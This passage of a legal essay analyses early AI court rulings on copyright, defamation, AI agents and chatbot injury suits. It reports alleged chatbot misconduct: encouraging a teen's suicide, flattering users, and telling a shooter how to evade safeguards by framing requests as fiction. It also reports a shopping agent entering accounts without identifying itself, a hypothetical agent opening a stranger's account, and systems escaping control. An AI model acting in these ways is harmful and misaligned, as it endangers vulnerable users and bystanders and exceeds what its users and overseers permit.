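The main weakness of the lock-in thesis is that people remember the cases that stuck, and nobody has counted a full sample. Graham's argument that early rules persist draws on a handful of famous inventions. Rulings that ended dramatically, such as the one against Prodigy, are also easy to remember. Dull cases are the most likely to be missing, such as those in which a court reached a sensible result that nobody disputed, or a poor result that soon stopped mattering. Without them, nobody can say what share of first rulings last.

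A fair count would have to start from a list of technologies drawn up before looking at any lawsuits. Researchers might list every new consumer product that reached a tenth of American households after 1900. Some of these products would have produced no important ruling, and they would have to stay in the count.

The researchers would then need fixed rules for what counts as the first ruling and what counts as its end. They could separately record the first published trial decision, the first appeal decision and the first top-court decision, since the three gave very different dates for piano rolls. They would also have to record partial endings, such as the 1909 act, which ended the result in *White-Smith* but not its definition of a copy. The people making these judgments should not know what the study is testing, because it is easy to call a limitation "real" when it supports one's theory.

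An average that leaves out rulings still in force will understate how long rulings last. Suppose five of ten rulings ended after 5 years each and the other five still stand after 40. Averaging only the finished ones gives 5 years, but the true average is more than 22. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their statistical methods would work here.

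A study of how long first rulings last would most need a comparison group, because courts follow most precedents whether or not they came first. Researchers could compare each first ruling with a later ruling by the same court on a different question about the same technology. Suppose 60 percent of first rulings lasted twenty years and only 40 percent of later ones did. By the standard sample-size formula, the study would need about 95 rulings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Researchers would also have to read the history of each long-lasting rule to find out whether the original reason for it still applied.

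## What have the first AI rulings on authorship, copying, defamation and agents decided?

We can already tell whom each of the first AI rulings binds and whether its unusual facts narrow the rule, but we can't yet tell how long the rulings will last.

### A picture by the Creativity Machine

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author instead of himself, and said it had made the picture on its own. The office refused because it registers only works by human authors, and Thaler sued.

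The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett reasoned that the Copyright Act as a whole is written on the assumption that authors are people. Copyright belongs at first to the author and usually lasts until seventy years after the author's death, but a machine can't own property or die. Thaler replied that a company can be the author of what its employees produce. Millett answered that under the act an employer is only "considered" the author.

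Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and run the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he had waived it at the Copyright Office, where he insisted that the machine had worked alone.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands. It settles little, because almost anyone who wants a copyright can avoid the rule by claiming to have done some of the work. Millett noted that the act does not exclude works that people make with the help of AI. The harder question is how much a person must contribute, which Jason Allen raised in a 2024 suit in Colorado over a prize-winning image that he says took at least 624 prompts.

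### A search engine for lawyers

Most of the early AI cases are about copying, and the usual defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence built a rival service that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions, which nobody owns. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo had a question and four to six passages, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for that question.

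In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit ruled on September 29, 2026 that Ross's use of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough to protect, and Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's while hoping to compete with it directly. Ross's advertisements compared its service with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

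Neither fact is typical of disputes over chatbots. Ross's system generated no text of its own, and few authors can show that a chatbot's developer set out to replace their particular book. Ross was also bankrupt by the time the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled in 2025, and Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called its technology "a decidedly niche application". Bibas had earlier thought fair use was a question for trial but changed his mind. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz described his 2025 ruling as limited to its unique facts. The ABA Journal reported that Bibas found infringement of 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes and left the rest for trial.

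The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there. A chatbot developer can argue in those courts that the ruling doesn't cover its product, since the Third Circuit noted that Ross's AI was not generative. Copyright owners will ask the courts to apply the ruling to generative AI as well. Madigan (2026) argues for this wider reading in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance. Lawyers expect an early test of the ruling in pending AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

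The broadest reading of the ruling so far is in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site. Under this reading, training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging, which would cover a great deal of news and book publishing. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower and mentions only the similar purpose and the direct competition.

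Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the part of the ruling that has nothing to do with AI. The group thinks the judges misapplied the merger doctrine to headnotes. Under that doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. If the group is right, the mistake would also affect people who summarize legal rules without software.

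### Two rulings on books in one week

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart that the companies in their cases had made fair use of books by training chatbots on them without permission. The judges' reasons are hard to reconcile.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models and scanning the purchased books were both fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude's answers reproduced their books, so he did not have to rule on that.

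The pirated library put Anthropic in serious financial danger. Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, and about 480,000 books qualified, so the company could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills.

The piracy was an unusual fact, but Alsup's reasoning about training does not depend on it and so is not limited to cases involving piracy. The case settled because of the piracy, however, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning. It remains one trial judge's opinion, which other judges may find persuasive. Alsup ruled for the authors over how Anthropic acquired and kept the pirated books, but against them over training, so Mills's description of the settlement payment as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material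 is misleading.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. They had argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed no more than about fifty words at a time. They had also argued that Meta deprived them of license fees. Chhabria thought this was circular, because authors are entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair.

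Chhabria thought the better argument was that chatbots could flood the market with competing books, which he believed would often make training unlawful. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. The plaintiffs in Chhabria's case had barely raised the point and had no evidence for it. He wrote that his ruling did not make Meta's conduct lawful and meant only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record". Because the case was not a class action, other authors could still sue Meta with better evidence. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them, survived the ruling.

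Judge Chhabria clearly limited his ruling in *Kadrey*, but his opinion also gives future plaintiffs detailed advice on how to win. That advice is dicta, since it was unnecessary to the result, but it may matter more than the holding. The licensing argument he rejected may also return. If Mills has read the *Ross* ruling correctly, the Third Circuit accepted a version of it.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

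The European Union's top court, the Court of Justice, received its first generative AI case from a court near Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that between June 2023 and May 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot had reproduced its articles, including one about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. EU law gives press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, separate from the author's copyright.

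The Hungarian judges paused the case and sent the Court of Justice four questions. That court interprets EU law but does not decide who wins. Its answer binds any national court in the 27 member states that faces a similar problem, so the quality of the first set of questions matters even more than in an American case.

The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, thought these questions were poor. It called the request "factually murky" for confusing chatbots, language models and search engines, and for mixing up a model's training with its answers. It urged the judges to avoid a "rash decision" that might leave Europe paying foreign companies for AI services without helping authors.

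On November 3, 2026, an Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule, took much the same view of the training questions. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court not to answer them because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discussed training at length, calling some of his views provisional, and concluded that EU law generally allows it under an exception for text and data mining.

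For chatbot answers, the Advocate General proposed a two-part test in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The first part is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, such as by bypassing a paywall. The second is whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Gemini could therefore tell people about the dolphins but could not give them a close paraphrase of the article. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

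The opinion does not bind the court, which had not ruled by early December. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. This is the problem Schauer described, in which people who know one dispute well write a rule for a whole industry. If the judges follow the opinion, their answer will not include its remarks on training, but national courts may still rely on those remarks because they will have nothing more authoritative to cite.

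### The reader who checked

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who ran a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun rights group had filed. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money, but the suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, worked out within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

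In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the link he gave it and OpenAI warned users about errors. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone at fault under the stricter standard for public figures. The judge also found that Walters had suffered no harm.

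Two of these reasons depend on Riehl and would not help OpenAI against someone whose employer believed a false answer. The reason about carelessness applies much more broadly, because if general warnings and reasonable efforts to reduce errors are enough, they protect the company no matter who reads the answer or what happens next. The ruling binds no other court, but a judge deciding a defamation case about a chatbot has few other rulings to cite.

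Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would be a better test because people who read them rarely have the original document open. A court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews in 2026, though German judgments ordinarily bind only the parties. In the United States, a Minnesota solar company called Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers canceled contracts after an Overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike the plaintiff in Walters, Wolf River claims that readers believed the false statement and acted on it.

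### Who visits a website when an agent does?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered its customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

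A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop on March 9, 2026, reasoning that the customers' permission did not matter if Amazon had refused. As Harvard's JOLT Digest explains, the judge relied on a ten-year-old Ninth Circuit ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept using its customers' Facebook accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is legally responsible for an AI agent's actions, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The judges held that an agent is not a person under the statute and so could not violate it. They then concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers.

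The judges relied on how the Assistant works to reach that conclusion. It takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges thought the Assistant could not operate "wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). An agent that ran overnight on its developer's servers, using a stored password, would be a harder case.

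An agent could also go beyond its instructions. Suppose a customer asks for socks and the agent opens a stranger's account to use a discount. The customer did not intend to enter that account, and the agent is not a person. If the developer does not "access" anything either, the statute might cover nobody. The judges did not face that situation, and according to Retail Insight Network, they limited their ruling to the record before them and set no broader principles for AI agents.

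The opinion is published, so it binds trial courts in nine western states, including California. But it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), and on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the trial judge.

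The judges also wrote that banning the Assistant would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The New York judge who ruled on the frightened horse in 1900 gave a similar reason for leniency toward cars. This is a sensible reason to refuse an early ban, but it will no longer apply once shopping agents are common, and lawyers may still quote it then.

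### Is this a good way to make AI law?

Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that lawsuits like these already regulate AI in practice. The essay examines fourteen private suits over generative AI filed in American courts by October 1, 2023. It finds that lawsuits can help by forcing companies to reveal how their systems work, drawing public attention to a harm, and showing legislators concrete examples of injury. When a legislature is deadlocked, lawsuits may be the only practical option.

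The drawbacks begin with who sues. Most of the early suits were about copyright, and the essay worries that lawsuits will mainly serve groups with money at stake, such as established authors and artists. Copyright also gives these groups a claim that judges recognize, which people with other complaints often lack. When programmers sued GitHub over an AI coding tool, the judge dismissed their privacy claims because they had not identified specific private information at risk. Similar suits also tend to end up before the same few judges. Solow-Niederman adds Schauer's worry that judges generalize from unrepresentative facts.

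The later rulings support the point about who sues. Thaler, Thomson Reuters, the writers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and Like Company all sued over copyright or the similar right of press publishers, and Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world, sued Perplexity. The worry about a few judges looks weaker, since Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same court and disagreed within two days of each other.

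But case-by-case law can avoid fixing a rule too early. A statute has to cover every chatbot at once, while a judge can decide one dispute and wait. New York's top court took that approach in a 1999 case involving Prodigy, when it declined to rule on questions the record could not settle. The AI rulings show similar restraint. Chhabria limited his ruling to the arguments he heard, the Ninth Circuit limited its to one browser, and the Third Circuit stressed that Ross's tool was not generative. Congress, by contrast, acted quickly on bulletin boards in 1995, and the rule it passed that winter is still in force.

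The argument is strongest where courts can wait, and weakest in Europe, where one answer to a badly framed question will bind every national court. Even in the United States, a court that writes a narrow ruling cannot make later judges read it narrowly. Blackmun stressed how little a pen register revealed, but 34 years later the NSA was relying on his opinion to collect phone records in bulk. Waiting also harms people who cannot afford to bring the next case.

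Solow-Niederman suggests that the remedy may be more lawsuits. A wider range of plaintiffs would show judges more kinds of facts, and families have since begun suing over deaths and injuries. But more suits improve the law only if some of them reach a ruling. The largest AI copyright case so far settled for a payment, so no appeal court considered whether Alsup was right about training.

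## What are the first chatbot injury cases deciding?

Lawsuits over deaths and injuries have resolved even fewer legal questions than the copyright suits. By early September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than fifty suits from people who say ChatGPT harmed them or a relative (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The fullest opinion on the main questions comes from a case against a smaller company, which the parties settled before any appeal.

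### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Orlando, Florida, began using it in 2023, around his fourteenth birthday, and spent months talking with bots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he withdrew from his family, the bots exchanged sexual messages with him, and he told one of them he was thinking about suicide. He killed himself in February 2024, shortly after that bot urged him to "come home" to it.

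Garcia sued in federal court in October 2024. The defendants included the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on similar models at Google, which later rehired them. Her claims included product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, and violating Florida's consumer protection law.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the company had deliberately inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the others proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. Conway also found that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had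 supplied a component.

The company's main defense was free speech. It cited older cases in which makers of songs, films and games defeated suits blaming them for suicides and violence. Conway thought the comparison was not enough because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that they are. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She had only declined to decide the question of whether chatbot output is speech in the company's favor before seeing evidence, though some headlines reported that chatbots had no free speech rights.

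Character Technologies asked Conway to allow an appeal on the speech question before the case ended. A federal trial judge can do this if the legal question is important and doubtful and the appeal might shorten the case, but Conway refused. In January 2026, ten months before the trial was due, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not publish.

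Conway's opinion therefore binds no other judge, and no appeals court reviewed it. Other judges may still find it persuasive, especially since there are few other opinions to consult. Its statement on speech is the easiest part to overstate, because Conway declined to hold that the chatbot's output is speech without deciding that it isn't.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine*. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than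 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases were about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition on February 3, 2026 to coordinate twelve suits, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over.

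The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally valid.

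The order decided nothing about AI, so National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) is premature in calling this "the Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability". But the order named the First Appellate District in San Francisco as the reviewing court, so the first California appellate ruling on these questions will probably come from there. If the court publishes that ruling, it will bind trial courts throughout the state. Judges in coordinated cases usually try a few representative suits first, which lets them choose more typical facts than chance would provide, but OpenAI can still settle any suit the judges choose.

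### Two shootings

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police and decided not to, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She opened another account and kept using the chatbot.

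Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, and teachers and students filed 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's exit from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued too.

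OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A dismissal on that ground would leave the questions about AI to Canadian judges. OpenAI also denies that it had a legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarizes a less redacted version of its argument, which became public on December 7. The company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

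A December 3 ruling lets the public check those figures against many of the conversations. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret, except for advice on weapons and explosives and some other narrow redactions. She found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law restricting the disclosure of people's messages, applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

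A widow has also sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

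### The states' suits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, mainly under consumer protection law. He is also investigating possible criminal charges. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

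On October 14, eight more states sued separately, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same wording. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that alleges deception does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that software is a product, which are among the hardest questions in the families' suits. But a ruling that OpenAI misled parents would not establish how safe a chatbot has to be.

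| Case | Ruling | What it settled about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, 2025 | Most claims could proceed; no early appeal | Nothing binding; a persuasive opinion on products, speech and duty |
| *Raine* and 11 others, February 2026 | Coordinated and paused | Nothing, but it chose the reviewing court |
| *Florida v. OpenAI*, September 2026 | Returned to state court | Nothing, but state judges will decide it |
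| Tumbler Ridge suits, December 2026 | Most chat logs made public | OpenAI had not shown that a federal privacy law covers ChatGPT |

### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families cannot rely on product liability and would have to prove negligence.

OpenAI's position has support in earlier cases. Product liability grew up around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and worried that liability without fault would make authors afraid to publish. A chatbot also writes a new answer for each person, which makes it seem more like an adviser than a physical product.

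The families can quote the same opinion, in which the judges accepted that aeronautical charts are products because pilots use them as tools. The judges also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product. OpenAI supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people, and no employee exercises judgment over any conversation. The families' petition lists features that OpenAI chose for all users, including a memory for intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with the user.

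Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it works well for age checks but less well for flattery, which exists only in the words. But a company can change how much a model flatters users without approving any particular sentence, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was too agreeable. That is a good reason to treat flattery as a design feature, though a jury would still have to hear about the words to decide whether it caused harm.

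Whether a chatbot counts as a product may matter less than the lawyers on both sides suggest. A plaintiff who loses on that question can still sue for negligence, which often requires much the same evidence as a design defect claim, including what the company tested and what safer version it could have released.

### Is the output protected speech?

A company that wants protection for a chatbot's answers can invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive information. Someone asking about politics, medicine or religion has a stake in the answer whether or not a person wrote it. If judges treated the output as unprotected, a legislature could apparently ban chatbots from criticizing the legislature. Some writers add that developers express themselves through the choices they make in training.

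The plaintiffs answer that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or knew them in advance. A songwriter whose lyrics upset a listener intended those lyrics, but OpenAI does not claim that it intended to say anything in its messages to Adam Raine. On this view, a harmful answer is a malfunction, which the law has never protected.

Courts could accept that the output is speech and still allow some claims. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The First Amendment does not protect someone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and the case settled before trial. An AI company is unlikely to concede this, so plaintiffs would have to prove knowledge with other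 evidence. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooter.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model wrote?

Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information, but only when someone else provided that information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. OpenAI's model generated the messages to Raine, so it is hard to describe them as someone else's.

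Character Technologies did not use Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, but OpenAI has raised it in *Raine*. A company can argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, and that the user's own prompts steer the result. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites. The argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it gives a teenager advice that appears on no page. At the hearing in the YouTube case over the Paris attacks, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect content an AI program generates.

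Section 230 immunity is probably the weakest of the companies' defenses, but it would be the most powerful if it worked, because it would end most of these suits before anyone gathered evidence. The Fourth Circuit's 1997 ruling for AOL had that effect on suits against online services over their users' posts.

### Must a company warn about a dangerous user?

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 California case. A student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The state's top court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. California later limited this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty because it is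 not a therapist.

Even if a court compared OpenAI to a therapist, the limit would be a problem for the Tumbler Ridge families unless Van Rootselaar named a target. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim by the parents of a murdered boy. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, but the court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular.

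OpenAI also has a practical argument that, at its scale, most warnings would be false. Suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack. With 700 million weekly users, the number OpenAI claimed in August 2025, that is 70 people. If software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000, it will produce 63 correct warnings and about 70,000 false ones. Police could not investigate them all, and many people would stop discussing their worst thoughts with a chatbot or anyone else.

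This objection is much weaker when employees have already looked at an account, as in Van Rootselaar's case, where OpenAI had banned her and staff had debated calling the police. The plaintiffs can ask for a narrow duty that applies only after human review. But a company could then avoid the duty by never reviewing accounts, which was the problem in the Prodigy case. A court could prevent this by requiring reasonable monitoring, but that would considerably reduce users' privacy.

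The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction. Someone who adds to a risk has a duty that a bystander does not, so the families' case will be stronger if the logs show that ChatGPT helped her than if OpenAI only stayed silent.

### Does the user's own act break the chain?

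A defendant is liable only if its conduct caused the harm in a sense the law recognizes. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for jails, hospitals and defendants who drove the person to lose control. OpenAI blames Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. Defendants usually have an even stronger defense when the harm comes from an adult's deliberate crime. In November 2026 New York's top court upheld a lower appeal court's dismissal of the Buffalo shooting suits, partly because it found that crime too extraordinary to foresee.

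The families reply that an act cannot break the chain of causation if it is what the defendant should have guarded against. If someone leaves a loaded gun with a child, the child's decision to fire it is no defense. OpenAI built software to detect messages about self-harm, which makes it difficult to call self-harm unforeseeable. The Buffalo ruling is also easy to distinguish from Tumbler Ridge, because the Buffalo plaintiffs complained about design features that affected every user, while in Tumbler Ridge OpenAI had singled out one user's messages about violence.

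The cases may not produce a single answer, since each result could depend on what the user told the chatbot. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI can also point out that its ban came eight months before the attack, which makes it harder to prove that a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

### How close are these cases to the harms safety researchers fear most?

Many AI safety researchers worry most about two kinds of disaster. In one, a person uses AI to carry out an attack that would otherwise be too difficult, such as releasing an engineered disease. In the other, an AI system acts outside human control. The first injury cases were very different from both. Setzer and Raine were lonely or distressed teenagers who talked to a chatbot for months and harmed themselves. Each was a customer, and his conversations left a nearly complete record.

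The cases have become less uniform. Only two of the first eight suits against OpenAI involved minors. The shootings, the Connecticut killing and a newer suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*) all involve people who never used the chatbot. But the companion pattern persists even in these cases. Corley wrote that "a central issue" in the Tumbler Ridge suits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

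A loss for the families might set a broader precedent than a win. If a court held OpenAI liable because ChatGPT cultivated a vulnerable person's dependence, a later judge could easily distinguish the case of a biologist who asked five technical questions and got five useful answers. But if a court held that a user broke the chain of causation by lying about wanting information for a novel, that ruling would protect a company just as well against the victims of a terrorist who told the same lie.

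Rulings on causation and the duty to third parties are therefore the most likely to carry over to cases about attacks. A ruling that a company must act when its staff learn of a threat could apply directly to a user asking about pathogens, though probably only if judges drop the requirement of an identifiable victim. It would not affect models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't read their messages or ban them.

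If the plaintiffs in *Raine* establish that a chatbot is a product, people hurt in an attack could also benefit, because bystanders can usually sue over a defective product. But product liability normally begins when a company sells or supplies something, so it might not cover a system that escaped during testing. Victims of that system would probably have to rely on negligence or on strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

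Causation would be simpler in a case where an AI system acted by itself than in a suicide case, because no human decision would come between the company and the harm. The Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case that an AI agent is not a person under the anti-hacking law. If injury law took the same view, a developer could not blame its agent as it might blame a user, though it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Free speech and Section 230 would also matter less, since an act like breaking into a computer is not publishing.

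The states' October suits come closest to addressing this kind of harm. The states allege that "rogue" agents may commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa has a separate count over testing autonomous agents. If that count survives a motion to dismiss, an Iowa judge may be the first to say what care a company owes the public while testing a system.

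## What could planned lawsuits achieve for AI safety?

The families suing over chatbots want a remedy for their own losses. Other people bring, fund or join lawsuits mainly to change rules or conduct beyond the case itself. Lawyers call this strategic litigation. Campaigners have done it for more than a century, with mixed results, and a few groups now do it over AI.

### Planned cases in other fields

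One of the most famous planned cases produced the opposite of the rule its organizers wanted. In 1892 a citizens' committee in New Orleans set out to challenge a Louisiana law requiring separate railroad cars for Black and white passengers. The railroad cooperated because it did not want to pay for extra cars. The first volunteer, Daniel Desdunes, bought a ticket to another state, and his prosecution failed because Louisiana's top court had decided that the law could not cover interstate travel. The next volunteer, Homer Plessy, therefore bought a ticket for a trip within Louisiana and sat in the white car, where a detective working for the committee arrested him.

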